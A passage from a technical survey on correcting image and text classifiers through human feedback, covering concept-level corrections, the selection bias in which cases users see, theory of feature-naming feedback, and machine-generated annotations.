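| Dataset | Pixels, no correction | Pixels, with masks | Concepts, no correction | Concepts, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes | 70.3% | 70.8% | 81.7% | 91.3% |
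| Seven classes | 84.5% | 89.3% | 91.0% | 95.0% |

On the three-class data, the masks made the maps look better but barely changed accuracy. This makes sense because the greyness is part of the cube, which is a relevant object. Corrections to the table raised accuracy by nearly ten points. On the seven-class data, masks raised accuracy by 4.8 points and concept corrections by 4.0, so pixel feedback doesn't always fail.

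The comparison also favours the concepts in two ways. The simulated user supplied the true class rules, attribute by attribute, which is far more information than an outline of the right objects. The first module had also already learned to recognise the attributes from labelled scenes, so people had supplied the set of attributes before the first correction. When Stammer and colleagues gave the second module error-free tables, its test accuracy was close to perfect, which suggests that most of the remaining errors came from misread objects.

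With named attributes, a user can also choose how far a correction reaches. Stammer and colleagues let feedback apply to one sample, all samples of a class, or the whole dataset. They tested the widest option with a single rule, that grey should never count. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The rule was correct for every class, but it seems to have improved accuracy on class 1 at the expense of the others. However, the results varied considerably between training runs, and the figures don't show which of the other two classes got worse or why.

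### Concepts that the network learned for itself

The objects in CLEVR-Hans have a few attributes that anyone can name. Most tasks have no such list of attributes, so some researchers show users the features a network has learned and let them reject the bad ones.

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, do this for text. Their convolutional networks turn a document into 30 numbers, each of which responds to certain phrases of two to four words. For each of these features, the program draws a word cloud of the phrases in the training data that activate it most. It asks people which class the cloud fits, and switches the feature off if their answer differs from the class it supports in the network. With $\mathbf{f}$ for the features and $W$ for the weights of the last layer, the class probabilities become

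$$\mathbf{p}=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl((W\odot Q)\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}\bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ holds the constants and $Q$ is a grid of ones, with zeros in the column of every rejected feature. The program then retrains the remaining weights of the last layer. Unlike an explanation penalty, this guarantees that the rejected feature has no effect on any document.

Ten workers on Mechanical Turk judged each cloud. In networks that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, they switched off an average of 14 of the 30 features, many of which responded to the names of frequent posters. The networks' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects. The word-deletion experiment on the newsgroup posts also used corrections from real people.

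Gender bias was harder to remove from networks that judged from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or a nurse. Workers reduced the difference in error rates between men and women by switching off features, but they kept features that responded to phrases like "she supervises nursing students", because nursing is relevant. When one annotator switched off every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word, the bias fell further and the F1 score dropped only from 0.950 to 0.933.

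In networks that detected abusive language, the workers' corrections made the gender bias worse. Many of the features they kept responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". A user can only keep or reject such a feature as a whole. Rejecting all of them switched off 18 of the 30 features and lowered the F1 score on the original data by 4%, though it reduced bias on most measures.

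**ProtoPDebug**, the program by Bontempelli and colleagues, applies the same idea to images. It works on part-prototype networks, which classify a picture by comparing its patches with patches they have stored from the training images. If one of the stored patches shows a branch instead of a bird, the user rejects it, for one class or for all. The program adds the patch to a list of forbidden concepts and penalises any stored patch that resembles it. If $d$ is the distance between two patches in the network's internal representation, their resemblance is

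$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, this is 9.2 for identical patches, 0.69 when the squared distance is 1, and 0.10 when it is 10. The correction therefore reaches patches that the *network* treats as similar. If the network represents snow in shadow far away from sunlit snow, rejecting one hardly affects the other.

In a test with five bird species, Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training images of three species. After three corrections, one per square, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained on images without squares. An earlier method that used pixel masks did no better than no correction when three images had masks, and it still did worse than ProtoPDebug when every training image had one. The squares looked the same in every picture of a class, which is the ideal case for this kind of feedback.

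Natural backgrounds were a harder test. On the five species where the background misled the network most, the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and most of the gain came from one species. Correcting one fault sometimes produced another. For example, after the user rejected the tree branches for one species, the network stored a picture of a chain. When the network had to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from sources other than its training data, several rounds of correction raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement but still far from a reliable diagnosis.

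All this feedback depends on the quality of the concepts. The cue the user objects to has to be in the vocabulary and separate from the cues she wants to keep, which was not the case for the abusive phrases. She also has to understand what each concept stands for. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues got less promising results with recurrent networks, possibly because the word clouds didn't describe those features accurately, and they point out that with the language model BERT, users would face 768 features. Finally, the prediction has to depend on the input only through the concepts. If the detector for "fur" also responds a little to snow, the classifier can go on using snow after the user has removed the "snow" concept. Teso and colleagues warn that such imperfections are hard to spot. The methods also need more access than a query interface gives. FIND has to change the network's last layer,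 and ProtoPDebug works only on networks that already store patches.

### Which cases the user gets to see

However far a correction reaches, it starts from a case that somebody has put in front of the user. A program like CAIPI usually picks cases about which the classifier is uncertain. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, point out that this choice leaves out the mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. The user sees mostly sensible predictions with sensible explanations and comes to think too well of the classifier, even if each explanation is faithful. They call this narrative bias and define it as

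$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(x_t)-R_T$$

where $L_t(x_t)$ is the classifier's loss on the case shown in round $t$ and $R_T$ is its expected loss on all cases after the last round. If it got 5 of the 100 cases shown wrong but gets 20% of all cases wrong, the bias is −0.15.

The formula can understate the problem because it also counts mistakes from early rounds that retraining has since fixed. Suppose the classifier is still wrong a fifth of the time, and the user has seen it get 20 of 100 cases wrong, all in the first 40 rounds. The formula then gives a bias of zero, even though the user has just seen 60 correct answers in a row.

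Popordanoska and colleagues demonstrate the effect with 100 red points in 25 small clusters, surrounded by 941 blue points. Their classifier started with a few labelled points, and the points with the least certain predictions were then labelled and added to its training data. After 140 of these additions, most of the added points were at the edges of red clusters it had already found, and it still confidently labelled other red clusters blue. A wolf classifier trained without any pictures of huskies in snow would behave in much the same way.

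Their remedy is to let the user choose the cases with the help of a global summary. The program fits a small set of rules to the classifier's predictions, usually 5 to 30 in their experiments, and the user looks for a wrong rule and supplies a case that contradicts it. If the rule is "if there is snow, then 'wolf'", for example, the user would look for a husky in the snow. The related paper *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020) describes the same loop as asking the user for an example with a high loss. Popordanoska and colleagues stress that showing the summary would not have the same effect if the program still chose the cases.

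The summary introduces an error of its own. Let $h$ be the classifier and $h^*$ the correct one, let $g$ and $g^*$ be their summaries, and let $\rho$ be the largest share of cases on which any classifier and its summary disagree. Then

$$L(h,h^*)\le L(g,g^*)+2\rho$$

where $L$ is the share of cases on which two models differ. If $\rho$ is 5%, a user who has removed every error visible in the summary may still have a classifier that is wrong on 10% of cases. More detailed rules reduce $\rho$ but take longer to read. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest starting with coarse rules and letting the user zoom in on suspicious ones, or switching to the summary only from time to time.

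They report that their method avoided overselling the classifier and produced models at least as good as those from the alternatives. However, the supervisor was a program, and they had planted confident mistakes in the data by flipping the labels of whole clusters. The rules also need features that a person can read, such as a patient's age, so applying them to photographs first requires a vocabulary of concepts.

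### Feedback that names a difference

Dasgupta and colleagues proposed a protocol in 2018 in which the teacher names a feature outright, and theorists have since worked out how many mistakes a learner must make under it. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, describe each round as follows:

1. A new case arrives.
2. The learner predicts its label and, as an explanation, shows an earlier case with that label.
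3. If the label is right, the teacher does not respond.
4. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the right one and names a feature that the new case has and the earlier case lacks.

In one example, the learner calls a horse a zebra and shows an earlier picture of a zebra. The teacher answers that the new animal is a horse, because it has no stripes.

The 2018 version, called the component model, also specifies which cases such an answer applies to. It assumes the cases fall into a limited number of groups, each with a single label. The feature the teacher names must hold for every case in the new animal's group and for no case in the earlier animal's group. "No stripes" therefore separates two whole groups of animals, and the learner can apply it to pictures it has not seen.

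Bar Oz and colleagues analyse a looser version, in which $R$ groups each have a definition of at most $M$ features and everything outside the groups has a default label. They prove that the best learner makes at most $RM$ mistakes. Roughly, each mistake reveals one more feature of one definition. Suppose the only group is "wolf", defined as "straight tail and yellow eyes", and the default label is "husky". The learner has seen one husky with a curled tail.

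- A wolf arrives and the learner answers "husky". The teacher responds that it is a wolf, because its tail is straight. From now on, the learner labels every animal with a straight tail "wolf".
- A blue-eyed husky with a straight tail arrives and the learner answers "wolf", showing the earlier wolf. The teacher responds that it is a husky, because its eyes are not yellow. The learner adds yellow eyes to its definition.

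It makes no more mistakes after these two, which matches the bound of $1\times 2$. The bound doesn't depend on how many photographs there are or how many other features they have, and the definition doesn't mention the snow.

Earlier papers had studied only the component model. Bar Oz and colleagues extend the theory to any class of teachers. A teacher consists of two functions, one that labels each case and one that gives a feature for each pair of cases with different labels. For each class they define the DFF dimension as the longest run of mistakes an opponent can force while keeping all its responses consistent with some teacher in the class. This dimension equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. They construct a class whose dimension is 1, although no learner that receives only labels can guarantee a finite number of mistakes on it.

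The theory also covers teachers who make errors, but its guarantees there are weaker. In ordinary learning from labels, a finite dimension ensures that some algorithm has no regret, meaning that its extra mistakes per round, compared with the best rule in the class, shrink towards zero. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that a finite DFF dimension does not ensure this. No regret is possible for only some classes of teachers, and which properties make the difference is an open question.

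Real users would violate several of these assumptions. The teacher in the model responds to every mistake and always names the same feature for the same pair of cases. People in the income study often left no usable comment, disagreed over features such as sex, and asked for a feature to have a little less weight, whereas the protocol accepts only yes or no. There may also be no feature that holds for every photograph in a group, since a husky's tail is not always visible. The learner must be able to check any photograph for a curled tail, which again requires a detector for each concept. Because the teacher responds only when the label is wrong, a user who sees a correctly labelled wolf in the snow cannot object to the use of snow as evidence.

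### Annotations without annotators

The easiest way to make a correction cover thousands of inputs is to have a program produce the annotations. The simplest source of masks is a general-purpose segmentation program such as the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in any image. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *From Attribution to Action* that such outlines aren't specific to the task. In one picture with dogs, the segmentation mainly captured the surroundings.

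They propose ALIGN, which trains a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier $f$. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the masker produces a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1, and training pushes

$$f_y(M\odot x)-f_y\bigl((1-M)\odot x\bigr)$$

towards 1. The classifier should be confident of the right label when it receives only the masked region, and not when it receives only the rest. Further terms keep the mask small and smooth. In alternating steps, the classifier learns to make its Grad-CAM maps match the masks.

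No person confirms the masks in ALIGN, so its masker and classifier could reinforce a shortcut. The snow-only classifier, for example, gives "wolf" a probability of 0.98 with snow and 0.02 without. A mask around the snow scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while a mask around the animal scores −0.96. The masker would therefore learn to outline the snow, and the classifier would then learn to concentrate on it even more. ALIGN also trains the classifier alone for a while before the masker joins in, which gives the classifier time to learn a shortcut.

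Hong and colleagues report that ALIGN was more accurate than six other methods on two collections of photographs, including on images from sources that differed from the training data. This evidence about behaviour suggests that the masks often find the object. Their direct comparison of masks is weaker evidence. They blurred everything outside the mask and found that trained classifiers did better with ALIGN's masks than with SAM's, but a mask that preserved a shortcut would also do well on this test as long as the shortcut still matched the label.

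For text, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) obtains word scores from a large language model and trains a smaller model to match them. The procedure resembles LIME, except that each prompt to the large model lists all possible labels. Without that list, the scores tend to favour words that similar classes share. For a request to set an alarm, LIME may pick out "set" and "alarm", and a small model that learns to rely on these words may misclassify a request to check an alarm. The full method combines the new scores with those from LIME and Integrated Gradients, using the mean or maximum for each word. The paper reports better accuracy and robustness on three datasets.

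These scores record which words the large model uses, but nobody checks whether it should use them. If it associates "she" with nurses, the small model will learn to do the same. The paper acknowledges that scores from a model's own gradients inherit that model's biases. Combining scores from several sources doesn't necessarily remove such a bias. If three sources give "she" scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, taking the mean only reduces the high score to 0.33, and taking the maximum leaves it at 0.8.

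OSCAR, the method by Achara and colleagues, leaves people one decision, which is to name the attribute that should not act as a shortcut. A person could also check a sample of the machine's work. If a snow detector masks 1,000 photographs and she finds no mistake in 50 chosen at random, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the masks are wrong. But this check wouldn't reveal a rule that applies too broadly. With the road cameras, all 50 masks might outline the snow perfectly, and the classifier would still learn to call a road buried in snow passable.
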